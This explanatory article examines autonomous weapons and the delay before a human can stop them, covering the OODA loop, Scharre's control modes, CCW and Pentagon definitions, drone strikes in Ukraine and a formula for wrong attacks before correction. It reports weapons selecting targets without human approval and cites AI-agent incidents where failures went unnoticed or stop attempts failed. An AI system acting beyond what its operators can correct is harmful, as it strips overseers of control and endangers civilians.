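# Autonomous weapons and the delay before a human can intervene in emergencies and target changes

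## What an autonomous weapon is and where a person can step in

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can work this way to shoot down incoming missiles. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes a growing number of reports of autonomous weapons on today's battlefields. Such a weapon can malfunction or mistake a bus for a troop carrier. It can also work correctly while the reason for the attack disappears, because the enemy crew surrenders or a ceasefire begins. In either case, someone has to notice, understand what is happening, decide what to do and get an order through before the weapon strikes. Whether that is possible depends first on the stages of the attack at which a person can still control the weapon.

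### One attack, step by step

A loitering munition is a flying weapon that waits over an area until it finds a target, then destroys itself in the attack. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition in service since the 1990s, targets the radars of air-defence batteries. A Harpy attack runs roughly as follows.

Before a Harpy launch, a planner chooses the area to search, the types of radar to look for and the hours of the mission, and a crew loads these settings into the weapon. Anyone with authority over the mission can still cancel the launch at this stage, and has time to consult maps and a lawyer. The crew then launches the Harpy from a canister on a truck. It flies to the area and circles there with its receiver on, possibly for hours. A person could also stop the attack during this time if they had a radio link to the weapon and a reason to use it.

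Then a radar on the ground switches on. The receiver picks up the signal, and software compares it with a library of known radars. If the software finds a match, a person who saw it could still reject it, for example because the radar is friendly or stands beside a hospital. Otherwise, the weapon turns and dives. For a few more seconds, someone with a video feed could break off the dive before the warhead explodes.

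A person can't use most of these chances with the original Harpy. Its makers designed it to work alone after launch, so the launch is the last real opportunity to stop it. The same manufacturer's later Harop is closely related and does a similar job, but it has a camera and a two-way data link that let its operator look at the target, approve the dive and still call it off afterwards.

### The targeting cycle

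The steps from sensing to attack make up the targeting cycle. The best-known short description of it comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and Korean War fighter pilot who gave briefings on the theory of combat from the 1970s on. Boyd described a pilot in a dogfight who observes, orients, decides and acts, then observes the result and starts again, a cycle known by its initials as the OODA loop. He focused on competition between pilots, in which the one who gets through the loop faster leaves the other reacting to a situation that has already changed. Engineers spoke of a "human in the loop" of a control system independently of Boyd, but in writing about weapons "the loop" usually means the OODA loop.

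"Orient" is the step that requires judgement. Observing means collecting signals, which a good sensor does better than an eye, and orienting means working out what those signals amount to. In the diagram that Boyd settled on in the 1990s, orientation draws on previous experience, cultural tradition and new information, and on breaking these down and recombining them. The Harpy's software performs a very limited version of this step, in which it matches an emission to a similar entry in a library. That match cannot show whether the battery's crew has just surrendered, or whether the enemy has put a decoy transmitter next to a clinic. People also get these things wrong, but a person who knows about the clinic can use that knowledge, which a signal library cannot hold.

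Boyd's diagram also has arrows that run from orientation straight to action, bypassing the decision, because trained pilots often act as soon as they recognise a situation. Autonomous weapons tend to work this way all the time. Once the software has classified an object as a target inside the permitted area, the attack follows. To prevent a wrong attack, a person therefore has to ensure beforehand that the software will classify objects correctly, or intervene between the classification and the strike.

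### Three kinds of human control

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, Scharre (2016) sorted machines by the role they leave for a person in this cycle.

In semi-autonomous operation ("human in the loop"), the machine performs a task, then waits for a person's approval before continuing. The Harop works this way when its operator has to approve the dive. In supervised autonomous operation ("human on the loop"), the machine continues unless the person watching it steps in. An example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun with its own radar that protects warships against missiles. In automatic mode, it finds, tracks and shoots at incoming objects by itself, but a sailor at a console can order it to hold fire. In fully autonomous operation ("human out of the loop"), nobody can watch the machine and correct it in time. The standard example is the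 Harpy after launch. Scharre uses the example of a household thermostat while the family is away, because they find out whether it worked when they come home.

These are operating modes, and one machine can have several. The Phalanx also has a semi-autonomous manual mode, in which it fires only after the sailor approves.

Scharre divides effective control into the user's ability to predict how the system will behave where it will operate, including the conditions under which it will fail, and the ability to correct it when it does something unintended. A Harop operator can do both to some extent, but a Harpy crew can only predict, so its control depends entirely on the planner's choice of area, hours and radar types.

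The difference between supervised and fully autonomous operation is smaller than it sounds. Scharre writes that a supervisor can intervene "in principle", but that in practice some delay is likely because signals take time to travel and people take time to recognize a problem and work out how to fix it. The longer the delay, the greater the weapon's damage potential, meaning the damage it could do before a person corrects it or it stops by itself.

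### The official definitions

Diplomats and defence ministries have a different purpose from Scharre's. They need to say which weapons a rule covers.

These rules belong mainly to international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how parties to a war may fight and whom and what they may attack. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and must take precautions. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) states that these duties fall on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines".

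The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), here called the CCW expert group, is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty bans or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, and has 128 member states. The group dates from 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. It adopts texts by consensus, so any member can block a text.

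In December 2025 the group provisionally agreed to characterise a lethal autonomous weapon system as a functionally integrated combination of weapons and technological components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening during these tasks. ("Engage" is the military word for attack.) A weapon can still qualify if a person has set the parameters of its targets, as the Harpy's planner does. Despite the word "lethal", it can also qualify even if it can be used merely to damage objects or injure people. The group left room to exclude certain types later.

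Delegations spent months debating single words in the definition of an autonomous weapon. In September 2025 they disagreed over "identify" and "lethal", as Varella (2025) reported in *Make It or Break It* for the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will. The chair then restored "identify" and replaced "user" with "operator", according to Acheson (2026) in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. If a weapon must identify, select and engage targets by itself to meet the definition, one that relies on a person to identify targets may fall outside it. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), written just before the final session, describes the capacity to select a target without human intervention as the "definitional core".

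The group adopted its final report, including the characterisation in paragraph 25, by consensus on Friday 4 September 2026. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gave that date a week later in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript, though the session actually ended early on Saturday. Before the adoption, the chair stated for the record how the group understood the paragraph, and the United Nations has a machine-made transcript of that statement.

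According to the chair, the diplomats' characterisation depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of its intended purpose or primary function. The group had considered wording based on those criteria but did not adopt it. Taken literally, this test makes a Phalanx an autonomous weapon even when a sailor approves every burst, because the gun could fire without approval. In Scharre's terms, the gun is semi-autonomous when used this way, because his kinds of control describe what people are doing with a weapon.

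The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as one particular enemy formation. If they name only a category and the system works out which objects in it to attack, the weapon still falls within the characterisation. This implies that a weapon sent against one chosen formation can fall outside the characterisation, even if nobody picks the individual vehicles.

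The adopted text is not binding. It affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, but states interpret that wording very differently. Human Rights Watch reports that the text no longer mentions predictability or reliability after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. Those words concerned the first of the two abilities that Scharre says make up control, which is the only one a Harpy crew has. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the treaty's review conference failed in November 2026 to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

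The United States has had its own definition since 2012, in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it "can select and engage targets" with no more input from its operator. The word "identify" does not appear in this definition. The United States told the expert group in *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020) that it takes this approach because the people who use such weapons can rely on them to select and engage targets. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the directive (2026). This distinction is close to the one the CCW chair drew in September, and it raises the same question of how loosely a person may describe a "group" and still count as having selected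 it.

The current version of the directive dates from January 2023, and a new one is due. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update it, which put the deadline in early September. In July, with the update still pending, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warned that people routinely confuse the existing categories and that these may not work for different kinds of target groups. CSIS wants a larger change, in which the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike would count as a weapon system in its own right, along with the drone that delivers the explosive. If that software selects targets on a server, an operator who watches only the drone steps in late in the cycle.

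### Two meanings of "fully autonomous"

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it needs no further human input. The Congressional Research Service also calls this "full autonomy" and "human out of the loop", but Scharre uses those terms for a weapon that no human can correct in time. A weapon that needs no input can still accept it, since the directive's glossary counts supervised weapons, which an operator can override, as autonomous.

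A semi-autonomous weapon can also be impossible to recall after launch. The Javelin is a "fire and forget" anti-tank missile. A soldier picks out a tank, locks the missile's seeker onto it and fires. After that, nobody can call the missile back, even if the tank's crew climbs out with raised hands while it is in the air. The directive still classifies the Javelin as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target.

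| Weapon and mode | Does a person approve each attack? | Can a person stop it after launch or activation? |
|---|---|---|
| Harop, operator in control | Yes | Yes, until late in the dive |
| Javelin | Yes | No |
| Phalanx, automatic mode | No | Yes, if the operator is quick enough |
| Harpy | No | No |

Many arguments about autonomous weapons switch from one column of this table to the other. If "fully autonomous" means that no human can correct the weapon in time, then the statement that a fully autonomous weapon leaves no time for human correction is true by definition and uninformative. If the phrase means only that the weapon needs no human input, the same statement is a factual claim, and it is false for some weapons. It is clearer to call a weapon that needs no input autonomous and to keep "fully autonomous", as Scharre does, for a weapon that nobody can watch and correct in time. The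 useful question is then when an autonomous weapon becomes fully autonomous.

Some autonomous weapons are designed without a data link, so no one can intervene after launch. When there is a link, the operator cannot intervene in time if the response delay is longer than the time available. The response delay runs from the moment a correction is needed to the moment it takes effect on the weapon. The time available starts at the same moment and ends when the attack can no longer be stopped. Whether the operator has enough time can change during a single flight. While a Harop circles over empty ground, its operator may have many minutes to call off the mission. Once it dives, the operator has only seconds, and if the enemy jams the link, the operator cannot reach the weapon at all.

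## Why armed forces take people out of the cycle

Armed forces usually take people out of the targeting cycle to solve some other problem. When a missile arrives too fast for anyone to approve the shot that would stop it, the sailor at the console has no time to intervene, even with the gun's controls in reach. When an army short of soldiers gives one pilot five aircraft, the pilot can control any of them but may be watching another when one needs intervention. When jamming cuts the radio link to a drone just before it strikes, the pilot can't reach the drone even if there is time to intervene, and this is the only one of the three cases where a better radio would help.

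### Speed

Navies faced this problem early. A missile that skims the waves stays below a ship's horizon until it is close. The distance in kilometres at which radar can first see it is roughly 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the missile in metres. With the antenna at 20 metres and the missile at 5, the distance is about 28 kilometres. A subsonic missile such as the French Exocet, flying at about 300 metres per second, covers that distance in about 90 seconds. A supersonic missile at 850 metres per second takes a little over 30. The Phalanx gun can hit targets only within about a mile, so it has about five seconds to hit the slower missile and two to hit the faster one.

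On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. A lookout recognised the first missile seconds before it hit. The second struck about half a minute later, and the attack killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was in standby mode and never fired. In January 2024, CNN reported, citing American officials, that a Houthi missile in the Red Sea had come within about a mile of the destroyer USS *Gravely* before the ship's Phalanx shot it down. A subsonic missile would cover that distance in about five seconds.

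Air defence crews on land have similarly little time. Israel's Home Front Command gives people in Sderot, a town beside Gaza, 15 seconds to reach shelter once the siren sounds, and a battery has to intercept the rocket within the same short flight. Crews have more time against aircraft, though not much. After an American Patriot battery shot down an RAF Tornado in 2003, a British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

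Tank crews have the least time to react. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away arrives in about half a second. Israel therefore fits its Merkava tanks with Trophy, a system that detects an incoming round by radar, calculates whether it will hit, and fires a burst of metal at it. Nobody approves the shot, because an alert person needs about a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on. Trophy made its first interception in combat near Gaza in March 2011. Rheinmetall says its rival system, ADS, reacts in about 560 microseconds. The success rates reported for Trophy likewise come from its maker, Rafael, and the armies that use it.

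In all these cases, the main human decision is whether to switch on the automatic mode. A captain can make that decision hours ahead, after consulting a chart and an intelligence report. A hold-fire order is still possible, but with five seconds left it can do little more than cut short a burst that has already begun.

Faster missiles shrink these margins further. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers 100 kilometres in about a minute. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) wrote that cycle times "approach zero" when a force launches hypersonic weapons or defends against them. They gave no measured times, and they work for a company that designs how people and machines share control. They are still wary of full automation, and prefer a machine that waits for consent to one that proceeds unless someone objects. Their reason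 is that an operator who has to take part is less likely to trust the machine blindly. But they make an exception for situations where almost no time is left.

Cowen and Williams also worry about what they call brittle automation, which compensates for a fault without alerting anyone and then fails suddenly. In their example, an unmanned boat has seaweed around its propeller. The software holds position by running the engine harder, and the supervisor learns of the problem only when the engine reaches its limit. Cowen and Williams want the display to show that the machine is compensating, and how fast the problem is getting worse, while the supervisor still has time to act.

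### Broken links

Most attack drones in Ukraine carry a camera and a radio, and the pilot steers by the video. If a jammer blocks the video or the commands, the pilot can no longer steer. Jammers tend to be placed near whatever they protect, and a drone that drops behind trees or buildings loses signal even without jamming. The link is therefore most likely to fail in the last few hundred metres, where steering matters most.

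The usual remedy is software that takes over for that stretch. The pilot flies to the area, picks out a vehicle on the screen and locks on to it. An image-recognition program then tracks the vehicle and steers the drone into it. Valle (2026) reported in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, a June article in a Norwegian engineering magazine, that pilots still fly by hand and that neural networks recognise objects and guide the final approach. Reuters reported the same month that pilots still flew most drones in the war (AsiaOne, *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*, 2026). According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation from August, both armies had until then used machine vision at scale only in this last stage, after an operator had chosen the target.

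Once the link has gone, such a drone is in the same position as the Javelin: semi-autonomous, but beyond recall.

A strike on 6 July 2026 seems to have gone further. Russian Molniya drones attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. The Ukrainian specialists who dismantled the wreckage believe that nobody was steering the drones. Meduza reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that the one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Inside the drones, the investigators found a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer from the American chipmaker Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. The one in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so they could examine its terrain images, which would have kept the drone on course, and its code, which they say showed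 what kinds of target it was trained to recognise. They think that an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a gas station, and that the drone picks its own aim point on the approach, such as the propane tanks. Staples (2026), in *The AI drone that killed on its own*, adds that the drone that killed the three people missed the tanks and hit a wall close to where they were sheltering.

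The missing antenna strongly suggests that nobody could have called the drone off. It is much weaker evidence that the drone chose anything, since a cruise missile that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need an operator's link either. The claim that the drone chose its own aim point rests on Ukrainian officials' reading of its code, and Ukraine is a party to the war. The New York Times reporters photographed the Nvidia modules in two other wrecks, but their article does not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people. However, Ukraine had found similar wreckage before July, and says that Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these to be the first deaths that Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop.

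If the investigators are right, people chose the gas station, and the machine then selected which object there to hit. That selection was a small part of the targeting cycle, but it determined where the warhead exploded.

Leaving out the antenna is also a different remedy from last-stage guidance. A drone without a radio has no control link to jam and emits no signal for defenders to detect, but its users can't recall it, even when no jammer is nearby. Like the Harpy, it is fully autonomous from launch. Ukraine is working on something comparable. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that its forces are testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody had reported deaths from those tests by late August.

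An earlier claim of this kind became famous and has never been settled. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported on fighting in Libya a year before, in which forces allied to the Tripoli government pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel listed "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter with a warhead, among the weapons used in the pursuit. It wrote that such weapons could attack without a data connection to an operator, but did not establish whether any Kargu-2 had attacked autonomously or had killed anybody. The chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, denied the story in an interview with Nikkei Asia that June, saying that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses the button. The story was easy to believe partly because STM's own advertising had praised the drone's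 machine-learning algorithms.

Armed forces may use a weapon that can attack autonomously without letting it do so. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller writes that both sides in Ukraine have used weapons with a fully autonomous mode. The Russian Lancet can circle a set area and then attack a preselected target by itself, and the Ukrainian Punisher can attack by itself when it works with a smaller reconnaissance drone. Heller adds in a footnote that it is unclear whether anyone has used either weapon that way, because a person normally supervises both.

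### Numbers

Ukraine is also short of people. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, describes a front line that machines increasingly hold because Russia has more soldiers. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit that flies heavy bomber drones, assigns a single pilot to a raid by five of them, citing a lack of manpower.

The basic difficulty is that a pilot's attention is limited. Suppose a pilot looks at each aircraft in turn for ten seconds. With five aircraft, each goes unwatched for 40 seconds at a time, and with 130, for more than 21 minutes. Real displays do better because they can raise an alarm, but an alarm only helps with faults its designers thought of.

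Supply flights show how one operator can manage several drones when none of them has to strike a target. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system for cargo drones that is already in use at the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and software plots a route for each drone and keeps them from colliding. The drones fly without GPS, and the operator switches between them with a click, taking manual control only in the final minutes. The ministry credits the system with doubling one battalion's deliveries within a month, but does not say how many drones each operator manages. The drones take off one after another, so the operator can presumably also bring them in one at a time, which would not be possible with bombers that have to arrive together.

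The American drone software company Auterion has shown one way around this. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of a reporter's account, describes the company's demonstration on a Maryland farm. An operator zoomed in on the lead drone's video, picked five patches of pixels on a Cold War tank and pressed one button. Five quadcopters carrying chalk instead of explosives then flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the side of the tank one after another. The drones were semi-autonomous, because a person had chosen every aim point. But one button press committed all five, and anyone who then saw a reason to stop would have had to call off five attacks in the time the drones took to fly 200 metres. The company ran the demonstration under a clear sky and against its own tank, so it is weak evidence of how the drones would cope with smoke or decoys.

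Trials have reached much larger ratios of drones to operators. In an exercise that the US research agency DARPA held in late 2021, one operator directed 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones, according to Raytheon, which supplied the technology. The drones carried no weapons. The operator controlled the plan by assigning tasks, such as scouting a building, to groups of drones, and did not fly them individually. Psychologists have run separate experiments on how well a person can follow many machines and step in when one goes wrong.

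It also matters whether the drones work together. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls "swarm" one of the most overused words of the war, because people apply it to any large Russian attack with Shahed drones. Drones form a swarm only if they adjust to one another, which a hundred drones flying routes entered before launch do not do. Shield AI, another American company, announced in June 2026 that its software had coordinated two very different types of aircraft in this way during a test in Oklahoma. According to the company, as reported in InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026), people loaded only a general plan, and the software then changed courses and redistributed targets among the drones in flight without human involvement.

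When drones redistribute targets among themselves, a supervisor may call off one drone because its target has surrendered, only for the software to treat the target as unassigned and send another. Drones that operate separately don't have this problem. In a group, the order to stop has to apply to the target, and every drone has to receive it.

The same test also suggests that people could stay in the cycle despite jamming. One of the aircraft circled high up and relayed signals between the ground station and the attack drones, passing on new tasks when jamming blocked the direct signal. Such a relay could carry an order to stop just as easily.

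### The argument from tempo

Fast missiles, jammers and a lack of soldiers are practical problems, and an armed force can decide case by case how much to hand over to a machine because of them. There is also a more sweeping argument, which would take people out nearly everywhere:

1. The side with the faster targeting cycle wins.
2. A person in the cycle makes it slower.
3. Opponents will take people out of their cycles.
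4. So a state that doesn't want to lose has to take people out too.

Parts of the argument for taking people out of the cycle appear in many sources. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones: Swarm or Be Swarmed*, argue that Ukraine already uses swarms and that NATO needs to follow quickly. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the AI centre of Ukraine's defence ministry, told Reuters that Ukraine keeps a human in the loop on combat decisions as a matter of principle, but that AI systems could eventually become faster than people, who would then slow decisions down. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, found similar thinking in Washington and Beijing. A Pentagon plan for joint command calls for a decision cycle faster than the adversary's, and writers in the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese army's newspaper, expect AI to automate the loop, with machines taking over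 observation, judgement and action.

The claim that the side that completes the decision loop faster wins is usually based on Boyd, but Johnson thinks it misreads him. In Boyd's fuller version, orientation shapes what people notice, which options occur to them and how they act. If the orientation is wrong, a faster loop only leads to the wrong action sooner. Boyd also warned, in a passage Johnson quotes, that units at the bottom of a hierarchy move more quickly but have to fit into "the larger and slower rhythm of the higher levels", or the whole hierarchy breaks down. For example, a drone's ability to strike within one second of sensing a target is no advantage if the government agreed to a ceasefire an hour ago.

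Johnson doubts that machines can supply the missing orientation. He argues that they generalise from past data, while an enemy tries to change the rules and feeds them false data. People can infer the most likely explanation from little evidence, often badly, but well enough to have what he calls "a sporting chance".

Johnson's argument seems right about the popular reading of Boyd but less secure as a verdict on machines. His article is conceptual and includes no test in which people orient themselves better than software does, and AI systems have become far more capable since he wrote it. Heller would add that soldiers under stress often misread situations, so a fair comparison would set machines against soldiers as they actually perform. Several of Johnson's most persuasive examples, such as when a state should sue for peace, are also decisions that no weapon faces. And he grants that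 automation is generally an asset where the information is good and the judgements are precise and fairly predictable, which describes a Phalanx tracking a missile over open water reasonably well. He would reply that small tactical decisions have strategic effects, so automating them affects more than tactics. That is plausible for a strike on a city but hard to believe of a tank shooting down a grenade.

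Speed wins where there is little to understand, but it matters less as the situation becomes harder to understand. Tsvok's own forecast fits this better than the slogan, because he expects the advantage to go to the system that has more data and "better understands that data".

Human approval slows the cycle down, but the size of the effect varies enormously. A 30-second approval makes it impossible to defend a tank against grenades, but lengthens a two-hour drone mission by less than half a percent. Johnson points to mission command as another way to save time. Commanders tell junior officers what to achieve and let them choose the method, so the officers don't have to wait for permission from above.

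The prediction about opponents is coming true in part. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) writes that both armies have fielded semi-autonomous drones. Fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, according to McAuliffe, but hundreds or thousands could plausibly be operating within a few years. McAuliffe fears that the incentives will push aside human decisions about proportionate force and the protection of civilians. The prediction is also partly self-fulfilling, because a Russian officer can cite the tests in Crimea as a reason to hurry and a Ukrainian officer can cite the wreckage in Zaporizhzhia.

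Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is doubtful, because countering an opponent's fast weapon may require a fast defence rather than a fast weapon of the same kind. Automation has its longest record and easiest task in defences that shoot at missiles and grenades. The argument often doesn't apply to attacks, because the target may be fixed. Whoever planned the strike on the gas station in Zaporizhzhia could have marked its propane tanks on a satellite photograph days before. They needed a drone that jamming couldn't stop, not a quick decision. Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers can't block. Within the cable's reach, the pilot stays in control until the drone hits.

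## The delay before a correction and the damage done in it

A pilot with an intact fibre-optic cable can still be too slow, because the link accounts for only part of the response delay. The whole delay, which has to be shorter than the time available, has six parts:

response delay = noticing + understanding + deciding + obtaining authority + transmitting + taking effect

Rocket engineers already measure this kind of delay step by step. If a rocket strays towards a town, a safety officer on the ground can remotely shut down its engines or blow it up. *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, tells launch companies to diagram every step between the violation of a safety limit and the end of the flight, and to time each one to a tenth of a second or better. In an automatic system, the uncertainty in the total time is typically about a tenth of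 a second. When a person is involved, the human part usually takes the longest and has a much larger uncertainty. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022), the US nuclear regulator's method for estimating how often operators fail, divides that human part into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams.

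### What lengthens each part

Safety officers respond more slowly when the rocket looked normal before it failed, according to the FAA. A weapon that has picked the wrong target can look normal throughout, because it flies, dives and explodes as designed. Scharre points out that a Patriot battery has no sensors to show that it has shot down a friendly aircraft, so its crew has to find out some other way. Having many targets makes this worse, and The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine's Frontline* warns that human oversight can become nominal once there are more targets than any operator can review.

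A weapon can sometimes alert its operator to a problem. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) explains that, under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon that cannot complete an attack as its operator intended should ask for input or break off. That helps only with failures the software can detect. Incidents involving AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, give some idea of how often failures go undetected. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classified 695 such incidents and found that the failure went undetected in 152. The true share may well be higher, because a collection of known incidents leaves out failures that nobody found.

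People can notice a failure within seconds and still take minutes or hours to find its cause. Scharre writes that when the Three Mile Island nuclear plant began to fail in 1979, the automatic safeties and the operators all reacted within 13 seconds. But a repair tag hid the indicator light for a closed valve in the emergency cooling system, and the operators took eight minutes to discover that the valve was closed. They took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another valve had stuck open, because its indicator light had failed. The Apollo 13 astronauts heard a bang and felt a jolt, but they and ground control needed 17 minutes to find the cause.

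These times probably overstate the problem when an operator only needs to stop a gun, because the operator can order it to hold fire without knowing why it is shooting at a bus. At Three Mile Island, the operators had to find the fault because the core kept heating up after the nuclear reaction had stopped. A weapon's supervisor is in a similar position when stopping the weapon is dangerous or when it needs a new target.

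People who understand the problem may still not act. When an airliner's approach to the runway is unstable, the rules require the pilots to break off and go around, but they do so only about 3% of the time, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) notes that people avoid using the emergency stop in automated systems generally because the interruption is costly and the restart slow, which is likely one reason for such reluctance. An operator who breaks off a drone attack may lose both the drone and the target.

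Launch companies shorten the safety officer's decision by setting limits before the flight, so the officer only has to compare the rocket's path with a line. Some officers train to act before the rocket reaches the line, which makes their effective delay negative. The FAA doesn't let companies rely on a rule to abort when the flight is "obviously erratic", because nobody can say exactly when that point is reached.

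Authority is a separate problem, because the person best placed to stop a machine may not be allowed to. *The Law of Stop* contrasts this with the red button on an escalator, which anyone present can press. In an army, the person who sees children beside the target may be an infantryman from another unit. If that soldier has to call a headquarters, the officer who answers has to notice and understand the problem again, with less information. Commanders can nearly eliminate this delay by letting everyone who watches an attack stop it, though this leads to more unnecessary stops.

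Transmission is usually quick. A command sent through a geostationary satellite travels about 72,000 kilometres, which takes a quarter of a second, and the video that prompted the command took as long to arrive. Relays and encryption add more. But if a jammer blocks the link, the delay lasts until the link returns. A crew on the same ship as its gun has a wired connection and can also disable the gun by hand. Scharre points out that a remote supervisor can intervene only through software, and the same hack that turns a weapon on the wrong targets could also lock the supervisor out. A working link doesn't guarantee that an intervention will succeed. In 42 of the 695 incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, somebody recognised the problem and tried to stop the agent or take over, but failed.

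The weapon also takes time to respond to an order. The FAA counts an abort as finished only when the thrust has reached zero or the predicted point of impact has stopped moving. By that standard, an order to stop a diving drone takes effect when the drone has turned away, and an order to stop a gun takes effect when the last shell in the air has landed.

### Fitting the delay into the time available

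An example with invented numbers shows how much each part of the delay can matter. Suppose an autonomous launcher carries 20 small missiles and starts firing at civilian trucks. Its operator needs 5 seconds to notice the mistake, 4 to understand it and 3 to decide what to do. The radio takes 1 second and the launcher needs 2 more to stop, so the response delay is 15 seconds. If the operator must first get permission, which takes 75 seconds, the delay is 90 seconds, and a faster radio could save at most 1 of them.

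Engineers can also increase the time available for a correction. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Delay time* limits the delay of an automatic train stop to 8 seconds and requires railways to account for that delay when they space their signals. A train at 160 kilometres per hour covers about 355 metres in 8 seconds, so the signal has to stand that much further from the danger. Weapon users could gain time in a similar way by starting a drone's final run from further away. Missile defences do not have this option. According to ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a supervisor of the American Aegis and Patriot systems has "low single-digit seconds" to intervene.

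Any delay also means that errors at the end of an attack cannot be corrected. If the response delay is 15 seconds, no order can fix what goes wrong in the last 15 seconds before impact. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) cites a survey of proposed legal standards by the legal scholar Amanda Musco Eklund, in which the wordings range from "sufficient time" for intervention to being able to intervene "at any point in time". Because of this delay, no weapon with a human supervisor could meet the stricter wording if it were taken literally.

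### Damage potential

Scharre describes two components of control: predicting what a weapon will do and correcting it. Prediction makes failure less likely because a crew can avoid using the weapon where they expect it to fail, while correction lets them limit the damage once it has failed. Firlej and Taeihagh similarly distinguish indirect control, meaning how far people can trust a system's performance, from direct control, such as the power to override it.

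Damage potential concerns the consequences of a failure and leaves its probability aside. It depends on how much harm a single attack can do, which Scharre calls the inherent hazard: a 2,000-pound bomb is worse than a taser, and a weapon that targets people is more dangerous to civilians than one that targets radars. It also depends on the delay before a correction, the rate of attack, the size of the magazine, how far the weapon can reach and how many identical weapons are operating. Scharre lists these factors without combining them. A simple formula, which is not Scharre's, shows how some of them interact:

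attacks before correction = number of weapons × the smaller of (magazine, rate × delay)

The hypothetical launcher fires one missile every 3 seconds, so it makes 5 wrong attacks in a 15-second delay. When the need for permission extends the delay to 90 seconds, the launcher has time for 30 wrong attacks but only 20 missiles, so it makes 20, four times as many as in the shorter delay.

| Invented example: one attack every 3 seconds, 20 missiles each | 15-second delay | 90-second delay |
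|---|---|---|
| One launcher | 5 wrong attacks | 20 wrong attacks |
| Ten launchers with the same fault | 50 wrong attacks | 200 wrong attacks |

The launcher empties its magazine in 60 seconds, so a supervisor who needs longer than that to intervene cannot stop any of its attacks. Cutting the delay from 90 seconds to 65 would prevent no attacks, while cutting it from 60 to 35 would prevent about eight. An armed force that speeds up a slow chain of command may therefore see no benefit until the delay is shorter than the time the weapon takes to run out of ammunition. After that, each further second cut from the delay brings the same benefit.

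The figures for ten launchers are based on a single order stopping them all. If the operator has to stop them one at a time, the first after 15 seconds and another every 5 seconds after that, the last launcher fires all 20 of its missiles and the number of wrong attacks rises from 50 to 125.

The formula gives the number of attacks, so estimating the damage means multiplying that number by the harm each one does. It also treats the rate of attack as constant, but a weapon can attack only what it finds. A launcher beside an empty road does no harm, however fast it can fire. A weapon that covers more ground is therefore more likely to keep finding things to attack wrongly.

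### One fault in many weapons

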